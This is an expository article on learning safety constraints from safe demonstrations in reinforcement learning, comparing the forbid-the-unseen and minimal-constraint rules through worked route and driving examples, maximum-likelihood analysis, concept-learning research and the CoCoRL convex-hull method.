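# Learning Constraints from Safe Demonstrations: Forbidding the Unseen or Choosing the Smallest Constraint

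## What safe demonstrations show and what they leave open

Learning constraints from demonstrations means working out what an agent must not do by watching others who already respect the limit. The problem comes up in robotics and machine learning because many safety rules are hard to write down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give a kitchen example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. A friend who agrees to make toast or clean the dishes knows, without being told, not to break the plates during either chore. A programmer listing such rules for a household robot will struggle to express some of them mathematically and will forget others. The alternative is to record people doing the chores properly and infer the rule from the recordings.

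In this field, a demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone who respects the unknown constraint, so the recordings contain only safe behaviour. Other behaviour may be missing because it is dangerous, because it was slow or pointless, or because the occasion never came up. A learner that is going to act on its own has to decide how to treat this undemonstrated behaviour.

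### Rewards, costs and limits

Constraint learning usually starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the world is in some state, such as the position of a car, and the agent picks an action, such as a left turn. The world then moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, that depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task and can be negative to account for time or fuel spent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

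A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number to each step, a cost, and puts a ceiling on its total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\epsilon$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and ε is the ceiling. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and 𝔼 is the average over many runs of the policy. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own ceiling. The standard reference is Altman (1999), which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites for the definition.

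*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller that must keep a process below a maximum temperature and incurs a cost whenever it fails. The CMDP limits only the expected cost, an average over many episodes, so individual episodes may still overheat. If each overheated episode has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that overheats in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint (ignoring discounting). The constraint becomes hard, meaning that the agent must never incur the cost, only if costs are non-negative and the limit is zero.

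Much of the work on demonstrations uses hard constraints and describes them as sets. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs that the agent must avoid, which is equivalent to giving each pair a cost of 1 and capping the total cost at zero. They start from a nominal model, which is the learner's model of the task before it adds any unknown constraints. A nominal model of cars in general might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may be restricted to 100 km/h by the speed limit and to 4 m/s² by its engine. The learner has to find these additional restrictions.

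Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) uses demonstrations to infer the constraint that the demonstrators were obeying. Most methods assume that the learner already knows the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that without this assumption, different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same behaviour, so the learner cannot tell whether a demonstrator avoids something because it is forbidden or because they prefer not to do it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists the known-reward assumption among the restrictive features of earlier work and tries to learn individual preferences along with the shared constraint.

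### A bridge, a road and a hill path

Suppose a traveller can reach a goal by three routes: a quick bridge with a total reward of −2, a slower road with −4, and a path over the hill with −8. The nominal model allows all three. Every demonstrator takes the road.

The bridge's absence from the demonstrations needs explaining, because people who want the highest reward and can see a route worth 2 more than the one they chose should have taken it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into a method based on the inference that, if a demonstration is optimal and safe, every better-scoring trajectory that satisfies the known constraints must violate an unknown one. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the same inference. Its method fits a model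 of the dynamics to safe demonstrations, generates higher-reward behaviour near them, and uses that behaviour as synthetic examples of what the constraint excludes. It therefore doesn't need the online exploration, or the stored data from possibly unsafe policies, that ICRL methods have usually relied on.

How much the skipped bridge reveals depends on how good the demonstrators are. Chou and colleagues allow for demonstrators whose cost exceeds that of the best safe route by a bounded factor. If the bridge has a cost of 2 and the road a cost of 4, demonstrators who never exceed the best safe cost by more than 50 percent would have a cost of at most 3 if the bridge were safe. They take the road at a cost of 4, so the bridge must be unsafe. But if their cost can be up to double the best, they might take the road even when the bridge is safe, so their choice is no longer evidence against the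 bridge.

The argument also does not locate the danger. An unsafe trajectory only establishes that at least one state along it is unsafe, and on the bridge route that might be on the approach lane, the span or the exit ramp. Chou and colleagues narrow this down by looking for trajectories that score better on the demonstrator's objective and differ from a safe demonstration at a single point, since that point must then be the unsafe one. The learned constraint may still be wider than the hazard. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that such methods recover the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure, rather than the failures themselves. If the approach lane is one-way, for example, careful drivers avoid it too, even though nothing bad ever happens on it.

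A large penalty on the bridge would explain the choice of the road as well as a ban does. A penalty of 2.5, for example, would bring the bridge's value to −4.5, just below the road's. Liu and colleagues use a similar pair of routes to show when the two explanations lead to different choices. If roadworks lower the road's value to −5, a learner with the penalty takes the bridge at −4.5, but a learner with the constraint stays on the road. A penalty tuned to one task can therefore be too small in the next, which is a good reason to learn a rule as a constraint when it is absolute.

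The hill path, however, is worse than the road by 4, so a sensible traveller skips it whether or not it is dangerous. Scobee and Sastry describe a similar case in a small grid world, where the agent must get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The true rules forbid a diagonal step up and to the left, but an agent heading right would hardly ever want that step, so its absence from the demonstrations gives no reason to suspect a rule.

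### Two rules for what nobody did

In the study of fixed datasets, the support of the demonstrations is the set of states and actions that occur in the data with non-zero probability, which in the example is only the road. Coverage is how much of a policy's behavior the data represent, so it depends on the policy. The recordings completely cover a policy of taking the road but contain almost no information about a policy of taking the hill path. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) measures coverage with a coefficient that grows as coverage gets worse. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that consistent improvement from the data alone is impossible when the data omit some states that the best policy needs.

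A learner can respond to gaps in the demonstrations in two ways. The forbid-the-unseen rule treats anything outside the support of the demonstrations as unsafe. The minimal-constraint rule forbids only the smallest or least restrictive set that explains what the demonstrators avoided.

| Route | Reward | In the demonstrations | Forbid-the-unseen rule | Minimal-constraint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
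| Bridge | −2 | never | forbidden | forbidden |
| Road | −4 | always | allowed | allowed |
| Hill path | −8 | never | forbidden | allowed |

Both rules forbid the bridge. The forbid-the-unseen rule does so because nobody crossed it, and doesn't need the reward at all. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, limiting its learner to mixtures of the behaviour it has seen, without using the demonstrators' rewards. The minimal-constraint rule forbids the bridge because crossing it would have earned more reward than the route people took, so its conclusion depends on the reward in the nominal model being accurate. If the bridge charges a toll that the model leaves out, the true reward for crossing may be below −4, and the rule forbids a safe bridge that people avoided to save money.

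Methods differ in how they define "smallest". The preference for small constraints must come from something other than fit to the data because, as Scobee and Sastry note, if any set is allowed, the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable forbids everything that nobody demonstrated.

The two rules disagree about the hill path, and each can be wrong about it. A rule makes a false prohibition when it forbids something safe, and it misses a constraint when it permits something unsafe. Suppose two regions have the same map, but the hill path is safe though tiring in the first and crosses a slope with falling rocks in the second. Demonstrators in both regions take the road, because it is better by 4, so the two sets of recordings are identical. The forbid-the-unseen rule makes a false prohibition in the first region and is right in the second, while the minimal-constraint rule is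 right in the first and misses a constraint in the second. More recordings of people on the road would not help either learner determine which region it is in.

The errors differ in how they might be discovered. If the hill path is safe, someone may eventually walk it, and that single safe demonstration refutes the prohibition. No safe demonstration can refute a mistaken permission as directly, because people who respect the constraint never take the forbidden path. They can only provide indirect evidence, by avoiding the hill path on another trip where it would have been the better route, as they did with the bridge.

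On the original trip, both learners take the road and collect −4, so comparing them with the demonstrators would not distinguish them. If the road floods, the learner that forbids the unseen has no permitted route left and stays where it is. The learner that chooses the smallest constraint goes over the hill, even though there is no new evidence about falling rocks.

ICRL is what mathematicians call an ill-posed problem, because the data do not determine a single answer. If each of the three routes may be safe or forbidden, there are eight possible constraints. The demonstrations rule out the four that forbid the road, and the argument from reward rules out two more that allow the bridge. The remaining two, one forbidding only the bridge and the other forbidding both the bridge and the hill path, fit all the information available to the learner.

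In this small case, the minimal-constraint rule forbids only what every constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids, while the forbid-the-unseen rule forbids what any of them forbids. Lindner and colleagues prove a general result related to the forbid-the-unseen rule. For any policy outside their safe set, there are rewards and constraints that would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. Chou and colleagues work closer to the minimal rule, computing the cells that are unsafe in every consistent solution, which gives a cautious underestimate of the danger. Their method and the minimal rule differ when the constraint's location is uncertain. If either the approach lane or the span could be the problem, no single piece of the route is unsafe in every solution, but a minimal explanation still has to pick one. Kim and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion. They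 see no clear way to choose between constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits, and they aim for a policy as safe as the expert's instead of for the true constraint.

The first rule resembles an older principle in computer security, denying by default, which holds that a system should grant access only where someone has given permission. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, reproduces the classic statement of the principle, which credits it to E. Glaser in 1965. Part of the argument for it was that a mistake that refuses legitimate access soon draws complaints, while one that wrongly grants access may go unnoticed in normal use. In much the same way, a false prohibition is easier to notice than a missed constraint.

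Massacci points out that the principle assumes refusal is a safe state. This holds when a user is refused access to a file and leaves knowing no more than before. It can fail when software controls physical things. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an attack on a heating system's internet connection made the heaters reboot in an endless loop. This eventually shut the heating down, and residents were left in the cold for a week until someone disconnected the system by hand. Refusal can also be unsafe for a traveller who won't take the hill path while the flood water rises.

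## Why likelihood alone forbids everything not demonstrated

A designer can adopt the forbid-the-unseen rule on purpose, but a learner can also arrive at it without anyone intending it, by picking the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. This method, called maximum likelihood, is a standard way to fit a model to data. When applied to safe demonstrations, it inherently favors constraints that forbid more.

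### From rewards to probabilities

To work out how probable a demonstration is, the learner needs a model of how demonstrators choose. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, which assumes as much randomness in people's choices as the known facts allow. A demonstrator prefers better trajectories but does not always take the best one, and picks each permitted trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

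$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } C \text{ permits } \xi,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi\ \text{permitted by}\ C}e^{R(\xi)}$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) its total reward and C the constraint. The partition function Z(C) sums the exponentiated rewards of all trajectories that C permits, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The full model multiplies the reward by a number β that describes how strictly the demonstrator pursues it. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the demonstrator gets closer to optimizing perfectly. Scobee and Sastry fold β into the reward, which is equivalent to setting β to 1.

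If N demonstrators choose independently, and C permits everything they did, the logarithm of the probability of the whole set D is

$$\log P(D\mid C)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\xi_i)-N\log Z(C)$$

The first sum doesn't depend on C, because the demonstrated trajectories and their rewards are fixed. The learner can therefore raise the likelihood only by lowering Z(C). Every term in Z(C) is positive, so forbidding any additional trajectory lowers it. The only limit is that the constraint can't forbid a demonstrated trajectory, because that would make the probability of the whole set of demonstrations zero.

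If the current model gives probability p to the trajectories that a new prohibition would remove, adding the prohibition raises the log-likelihood by −log(1 − p) for each demonstration. This gain is zero only when p is zero.

Scobee and Sastry note that a learner free to choose any set of state-action pairs as its constraint will therefore forbid every pair that the demonstrations do not contain. A nine-by-nine grid with eight possible moves from each square has up to 648 state-action pairs, and one straight run along the bottom edge uses eight of them. After that single demonstration, no constraint has a higher likelihood than the one that forbids all the other pairs.

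Forbidding everything not demonstrated still permits slightly more than replaying the recordings. If one demonstrator drives through a junction from north to east and another from south to west, a trip from north to west is allowed because it uses only demonstrated state-action pairs. But Scobee and Sastry also forbid every action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions left, and repeat this until nothing changes.

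A learner that relies on likelihood alone can never forbid anything that was demonstrated, even though it favors forbidding everything else. If even one demonstration breaks a rule, the learner cannot infer that rule, however many others obey it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this as a limitation, because someone has to remove the violations from the data beforehand.

### The three routes in numbers

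The bridge, road and hill path have rewards of −2, −4 and −8, and every demonstrator takes the road. The maximum-entropy model gives these probabilities:

| Forbidden | Z(C) | Bridge | Road | Hill path | Gain per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1540 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | |
| Bridge | 0.0187 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 2.11 nats |
| Bridge and hill path | 0.0183 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.018 nats |

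A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Without any constraint, the model puts 88 percent of travellers on the bridge, so a recording of someone on the road is improbable. Forbidding the bridge makes the recording more than eight times as probable. Forbidding the hill path as well raises the road's probability from 0.982 to 1. This second gain is over a hundred times smaller in nats than the first, but a learner that simply picks the highest-likelihood constraint will still forbid the hill path after one demonstration.

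The learner shouldn't be confident that the hill path is forbidden just because no one has taken it. Under the model, about one traveller in 56 goes over the hill when the bridge is forbidden. If ten people make the trip, there is an 83 percent chance that all of them take the road even though the hill path is allowed. With a hundred people, the chance is still 16 percent.

A learner could weigh the two explanations instead of choosing the one with the higher likelihood. Suppose it already accepts that the bridge is forbidden and starts with even odds that the hill path is too. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the probability that the hill path is forbidden is 50.5 percent after one road trip, 54.5 percent after ten and 86 percent after a hundred. The maximum-likelihood learner forbids the hill path in all three cases.

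How readily the learner forbids a route depends heavily on the starting odds. Scobee and Sastry justify maximizing the likelihood by assuming a uniform prior, under which every candidate constraint is equally plausible before the data arrive. A ban on everything undemonstrated is then as plausible at the start as a ban on a single square. If the learner instead began by giving each route a 10 percent chance of being forbidden, a ban on the bridge would become more likely than not after two demonstrations, and a ban on the hill path after 122.

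More data would eventually settle whether the hill path is banned, but only if the model is right about how randomly people choose. After a thousand road trips, the likelihoods favour a ban by about 76 million to one. This would be excellent evidence if travellers took a route that is worse by 4 about once in 56 trips. If real people hardly ever do that, the thousand trips are almost no evidence about a ban, and the learner has inferred a rule from people simply choosing the better route.

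The gain from forbidding the hill path depends strongly on β. Halving β raises the gain to 0.127 nats per demonstration, and doubling it cuts the gain to 0.0003. In the limit of a perfect optimizer, the gain disappears and the two explanations tie. The absence of a bad option from the demonstrations is evidence that it was forbidden only if the demonstrator would otherwise have sometimes taken it.

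Scobee and Sastry saw this happen in their experiments. Their algorithm adds one simple constraint at a time and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. When they set a very low threshold in a simulated grid world and supplied fewer than ten demonstrations, the model's predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations very closely, even though a large share of the constraints the algorithm had selected were false.

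Kim and colleagues list this work among methods that often forbid everything the expert did not do. That is a fair description of the objective but less accurate for the algorithm, which restricts its search in order to avoid that outcome. With a higher threshold on the same grid, the algorithm forbade too little, missing the rule against the diagonal step up and to the left.

### When actions have uncertain results

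The formula for Z(C) is exact only if each action has a predictable outcome. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to worlds with chance in them. Their demonstrators cannot know in advance how the dice will fall, so the model adds randomness to each choice using only what has happened so far. In place of a sum over whole trajectories, it uses a value for each state x, which the learner computes backwards from the end of the task:

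$$V(x)=\log\sum_{a\ \text{permitted}}\exp\left(r(x,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[V(x')\right]\right)$$

Here x′ is the next state. The exponential of V at the starting state takes the place of Z(C), and the same drift occurs. Banning an action in a state removes a positive term from the sum, which lowers the value of that state and of the states that lead to it, and makes the demonstrations more probable.

When actions have random outcomes, a constraint can also cap the probability of entering a dangerous state, as McPherson and colleagues propose. A cap of 0 bans any action that could lead there, and a cap of 1 bans nothing. They show that lowering the cap never reduces the likelihood as long as it doesn't rule out a demonstration, so the learner should always choose the lowest cap that the demonstrations allow. They add a floor so that no state near the danger loses all its actions. Suppose drivers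 would accept a 10 percent chance of sliding onto the verge, but the riskiest recorded manoeuvre carried a 3 percent chance. The learner sets the cap at 3 percent, the most risk that anyone happened to take, which may be well below what the rule permits.

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. The first three constraints the algorithm added raised the likelihood steeply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth constraint was true, but the sixth was false and lay right on the boundary of the area the demonstrators had covered. The gain formula may explain why mistakes would begin there. Under the model, a slightly careless agent is more likely to enter unvisited places next to a well-used path than other unvisited places.

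### The same drift in adversarial learners

Kim and colleagues do not write down a likelihood. They set up a game between two algorithms, a policy player that looks for high reward under the current constraint and a constraint player that then revises the constraint. The constraint player looks for a cost function c that makes the difference

$$J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)$$

as large as possible, where J(π, c) is the expected total cost of the learner's policy and J(π_E, c) is that of the expert. It gains by putting costs where the learner goes and the expert does not. This is the argument from the skipped bridge in another form, because a policy in search of reward will head for the bridge, and a cost there separates it from the expert.

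Entropy regularization, a common practice in reinforcement learning, gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly, often to keep it exploring. Kim and colleagues point out that such a policy, if nothing else restricts it, has some probability of reaching every reachable state. Forbidding a state that the expert never visits therefore raises the learner's cost and leaves the expert's at zero, so the constraint player gains by forbidding every such state.

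The three routes show how close this is to the likelihood calculation. Suppose the policy chooses as the maximum-entropy model does and incurs a penalty of 1 each time it takes a banned route. At the start, banning the bridge gains the constraint player 0.879. Once the policy avoids the bridge, banning the hill path gains 0.018, the same probability that determined the likelihood gain. Without the randomness bonus, the policy would switch directly to the road, and banning the hill path would then gain nothing.

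The algorithm includes a penalty that discourages extreme constraints, but the penalty applies only once, while the constraint player's gains add up over all the rounds played so far. If the policy keeps visiting the hill, even at a low rate, the total gain from banning it will eventually exceed the penalty.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a penalty. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal in the right-hand column. They trained a neural network on demonstrations of one task and then mapped the learned constraint on a ten-by-ten grid. The map included every real wall, but it also marked 15 of the 64 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals, so a robot that obeyed the constraint could not have completed most of the tasks. The researchers attribute the false walls to the narrow coverage of single-task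 data, and training one network on all ten tasks largely removed them.

The result also depends on the range of constraints considered. In simpler experiments, Kim and colleagues allowed only constraints that were a linear function of the robot's velocity or position, and demonstrations of a single task were enough for the learned limit to converge on the true one. The constraint player had too few shapes available to fit a boundary tightly around the expert's path.

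### Learning from positive examples only

Psychologists studying how people learn concepts met the same problem. A child learning the word "dog" mostly hears it applied to dogs and is seldom told which things are not dogs. Safe demonstrations are also all positive examples, and the concept to be learned is the set of permitted behaviour.

Spencer, Perone and colleagues describe a learner who hears the new word "fep" applied to a series of white dogs with black spots. The learner is expected to guess that "fep" means Dalmatian, because if the word covered all dogs, it would be a suspicious coincidence that every example had spots.

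The mathematical version is the size principle, which Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, derives from the assumption that the examples are a random sample from the concept. If a concept h contains |h| equally likely members, the probability of any particular n examples is

$$P(\text{examples}\mid h)=\frac{1}{|h|^{n}}$$

as long as h contains them all. Smaller concepts therefore score higher, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The maximum-entropy formula reduces to this one when all trajectories have the same reward, because Z(C) is then proportional to the number of permitted trajectories. With unequal rewards, Z(C) is still a measure of size, but one that gives more weight to attractive behaviour. The word "small" can mislead here, since a small set of permitted behaviour means a large constraint. The size principle favours the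 forbid-the-unseen rule and pulls against the minimal-constraint rule.

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* uses a number game in which likelihood's preference for smaller sets is easy to calculate. A computer program accepts some numbers up to 100, and the player sees that 16, 8, 2 and 64 are among them. The examples fit both the 50 even numbers and the six powers of two from 2 to 64. If drawn at random, they are about 4,800 times as probable under the powers of two as under the even numbers, and the people in the study overwhelmingly chose the powers of two. But the set containing only 16, 8, 2 and 64 has a likelihood about five times that of the powers of two. Choosing that set is equivalent to forbidding everything not demonstrated. People don't consider it, because "powers of two except 4 and 32" is not a concept anyone would expect.

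Even among reasonable concepts, picking the one with the highest likelihood poorly predicts what people do. In the number game, this method accounted for 47 percent of the variation in people's ratings. Tenenbaum's model, which averages over all the concepts that fit, weighted by their probability, accounted for 91 percent. The two methods differ most after a single example, when many concepts are still plausible.

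An earlier experiment by Tenenbaum had the same result. He showed six people dots that stood for healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol and asked them to draw the rectangle that the dots came from. The maximum-likelihood answer is the tightest rectangle around the dots. People drew larger ones, with a margin that grew when the dots were spread out and shrank as the number of dots increased. They applied the size principle less strictly than maximum likelihood does, much like the learner that is 50.5 percent sure about the hill path after one trip.

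### How the demonstrations came about

The size principle depends on an assumption about how examples are chosen. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three possibilities. In strong sampling, someone draws examples at random from the concept. In weak sampling, someone picks objects without regard to the concept and then labels them as inside or outside it. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher who knows the concept chooses examples to help a learner infer it.

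The size principle doesn't apply under weak sampling. Suppose the travellers had never heard of any rule, and an inspector later marked each of their trips as permitted. A road trip is then equally probable under every constraint that permits the road, so the recordings don't favour any one of these constraints over another. Even the inference about the bridge fails, because the rule can't have kept these travellers off it. The absence of a behaviour is evidence of a constraint only if the constraint influenced what people did. The maximum-entropy model assumes that it did, since its demonstrators choose only among permitted trajectories.

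Teaching makes the inference stronger. A teacher picks examples according to how well they would lead a learner to the right concept, and a learner who knows this takes it into account:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)^{\alpha},\qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here d is the set of examples, P(h) is the learner's prior belief in concept h, and α measures how hard the teacher tries to be helpful. Each equation depends on the other, so one way to solve them is to start from random sampling and alternate between the equations until the answers stop changing.

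Suppose the learner again sees one road trip, with the bridge ruled out and even odds that the hill path is banned. If the traveller is just making the journey, the probability of a ban on the hill path is 50.5 percent. If the traveller is an instructor showing what is allowed, the learner can reason that an instructor who wanted to show that the hill path was permitted would probably have taken it. With α set to 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues use, one round of this reasoning raises the probability of a ban to 75 percent, a second raises it to 83 percent, and further rounds bring it closer to certainty. The forbid-the-unseen rule is therefore sound when an instructor is showing everything that is permitted, but works poorly when someone is just commuting to work.

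People seem to teach this way. Shafto and colleagues asked students to mark points that would help someone guess a rectangle. When the students marked points inside it, they strongly favoured the corners, so the tightest rectangle around the points is the right guess.

Learners respond to the source of examples too, though less strongly than early results suggested. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank repeated an experiment in which people saw three examples of a new word. They applied the word more narrowly when a teacher had chosen the examples than when they had picked the same kind of examples themselves. Across the original studies and five replications, the difference was about half a standard deviation, roughly a third of the first estimate for adults. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found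 that people followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently.

Real recordings rarely fit any of these categories exactly. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, give the example of someone learning how strong beer is. The learner's first four beers are all Australian, two are the same brand, and all are about 4.5 percent alcohol. Treating them as four independent draws would make the learner far too confident that no beer is much stronger, and a Belgian beer at 8.5 percent would be a surprise. Navarro and colleagues propose that each example has some probability θ of being a random draw and otherwise carries no information about the size of the concept, so n examples count as roughly θn independent draws. In their experiments, most people behaved as if they assumed a mixture of strong and weak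 sampling, but the proportions varied widely from person to person.

The likelihood formula for constraints does not discount demonstrations that depend on one another, because it multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. A hundred recordings of the road might come from ten commuters who each made the same trip ten times out of habit. If only ten of the recordings count as independent choices, the probability of a ban on the hill path is 54.5 percent instead of 86 percent.

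## Permitting only what the demonstrations cover

Maximum likelihood tends to forbid whatever nobody demonstrated. Lindner and colleagues adopt that rule deliberately, which lets them prove safety. Their algorithm is called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). In their problem, the demonstrators obey the same constraints but pursue different goals, like drivers turning different ways at a junction. The learner knows neither the constraints nor the demonstrators' rewards. Given its own reward, it must find a good policy that satisfies the constraints.

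### Building the safe set

CoCoRL first turns each demonstrator into a list of numbers. A designer chooses features, which are quantities that have a value at every step, such as whether the car is over the speed limit. The feature expectations of a policy are its expected discounted totals of these quantities:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

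With d features, every policy becomes a point in a d-dimensional space.

CoCoRL assumes that each hidden cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights φ. A policy's total cost J is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, and the constraint requires J to be at most an unknown limit ξ. With finitely many states and actions, this assumption doesn't exclude any cost function, because the designer can use one feature per state-action pair, so that the feature expectations count how often the policy uses each pair.

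Suppose that two policies are safe and that an agent tosses a weighted coin before each run to decide which one to follow. If it follows the first with probability λ, its expected cost is

$$J(\bar\pi)=\lambda J(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J(\pi_2)\le\xi$$

because an average of two numbers that are within a limit is within it too. The set of safe policies is therefore convex, which means that every point on the straight line between two safe points is also safe. CoCoRL's safe set is the convex hull of the k demonstrations, the smallest convex shape that contains all their points. A policy π belongs to it if its point is a weighted average of theirs:

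$$\mathbf{f}(\pi)=w_1\mathbf{f}(\pi_1)+\dots+w_k\mathbf{f}(\pi_k),\qquad w_1+\dots+w_k=1,\qquad \text{no weight negative}$$

Every policy in this set satisfies every hidden constraint, however many there are. The proof requires safe demonstrators, but they don't have to be good at their tasks. As in any CMDP, the limits apply to averages, so a safe demonstrator may still speed occasionally.

Lindner and colleagues use a small example to show why learning a reward cannot replace this approach. An agent has two actions, and the rules allow each one at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. A reward that makes coin-tossing optimal must value both actions equally, which makes the unsafe policy of always taking the first action optimal too. From a single demonstration of coin-tossing, CoCoRL gets a hull that contains only coin-tossing.

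### A hull worked by hand

Take two features: the number of steps in every hundred that a driver spends speeding, s, and the number spent too close to the car in front, t. The hidden rule is that s + t must not exceed 20. Driver A does neither and sits at (0, 0), driver B at (16, 4) and driver C at (4, 16). The hull is the triangle between these points, and its sides are three inequalities:

$$s+t\le 20,\qquad s-4t\le 0,\qquad t-4s\le 0$$

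Each side has the form of a cost and a limit, so together the sides define an ordinary CMDP. CoCoRL finds them with Quickhull and passes them, along with the new reward, to a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. The learner here has three constraints where the true problem has one, but this doesn't affect the guarantee.

| Driving style (s, t) | Inside the hull | Under the hidden rule |
|---|---|---|
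| (8, 2) | yes | safe |
| (16, 0) | no | safe |
| (12, 12) | no | unsafe |
| (22, 4) | no | unsafe |

The style (8, 2) is what results from driving like A on half of all trips and like B on the other half.

Suppose the new reward is 3 for each speeding step, because the passenger is late, and −1 for each step too close to another car. Driver A's style scores 0, B's 44 and C's −4. The learner drives like B because no style in the triangle scores higher. The best style that the hidden rule allows is (20, 0), which scores 60, so the learner's caution lowers its score by 16. Demonstrations at (20, 0) and (0, 20) would have made the hull match the hidden rule exactly.

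The ban on (16, 0) is odd, because that driver speeds exactly as much as B and never gets too close to anyone. The point falls outside the triangle because of the side s − 4t ≤ 0, which in effect requires anyone who speeds to tailgate as well. The hull depends only on which combinations occurred, and nothing in the method indicates that less tailgating is better.

### Why no larger set comes with a guarantee

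The guarantee can't extend beyond the hull, because any policy outside it might be unsafe even though every demonstration is optimal. To prove this, Lindner and colleagues suppose that the sides of the hull are the true constraints. All the demonstrators obey these constraints, and every policy outside the hull breaks at least one. In the example, the law might require speeding drivers to tailgate. Three drivers who were indifferent between all the legal styles could have produced the same recordings.

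The strongest argument for forbidding the unseen is that a learner that permits anything outside the hull will break the rules in some world that fits all its evidence. Such a learner needs a further reason to believe it is not in that world. The minimal-constraint rule bases this belief on a known reward and a preference for small constraints, both of which could be wrong.

However, the result holds only for a learner with no other information, and the worst case that justifies the hull includes very implausible worlds. Designers usually know more. For example, if they know that neither speeding nor tailgating ever makes a trip safer, they can permit any style that has no more of either than some point in the triangle. This adds (16, 0) without a new demonstration or any loss of safety.

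Another piece of information is that the demonstrators chose well. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues assume that each demonstrator is exactly optimal for some unknown linear reward and is not indifferent between all the demonstrations. Driver B could have driven like A or C, so B's reward can't fall when the style changes from A's to B's or from C's to B's. The style (22, 4) goes further in both of these directions:

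$$(22,4)=B+0.3\,(B-A)+0.1\,(B-C)$$

B would have preferred it if it had been allowed, so it must be unsafe. This is the inference from the skipped bridge, made without knowing the reward.

The same reasoning doesn't show whether (16, 0) and (12, 12) are safe, although one is and the other isn't. Policies therefore fall into three groups: certainly safe, certainly unsafe and uncertain. When it plans, CoCoRL forbids both the unsafe and the uncertain ones. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a learner that can request more evidence could start with the uncertain group.

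### What the proof depends on

One unsafe demonstrator can break the guarantee. If the data include a driver at (30, 0), the hull expands to contain (24, 0), which violates the hidden rule. CoCoRL cannot detect this, and Lindner and colleagues list the need for safe demonstrations as a main limitation.

The proof also uses each demonstrator's exact feature expectations, which a learner normally has to estimate from recordings. With enough recordings per demonstrator, any excess over the true limits is probably smaller than a chosen margin, but halving the margin takes four times as many recordings. A stricter version puts a confidence region around each estimate and permits only what lies inside every hull consistent with those regions. That set can be empty when there are few recordings, particularly when each driver appears only once, since a single trip is little evidence of how often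 the driver speeds on average.

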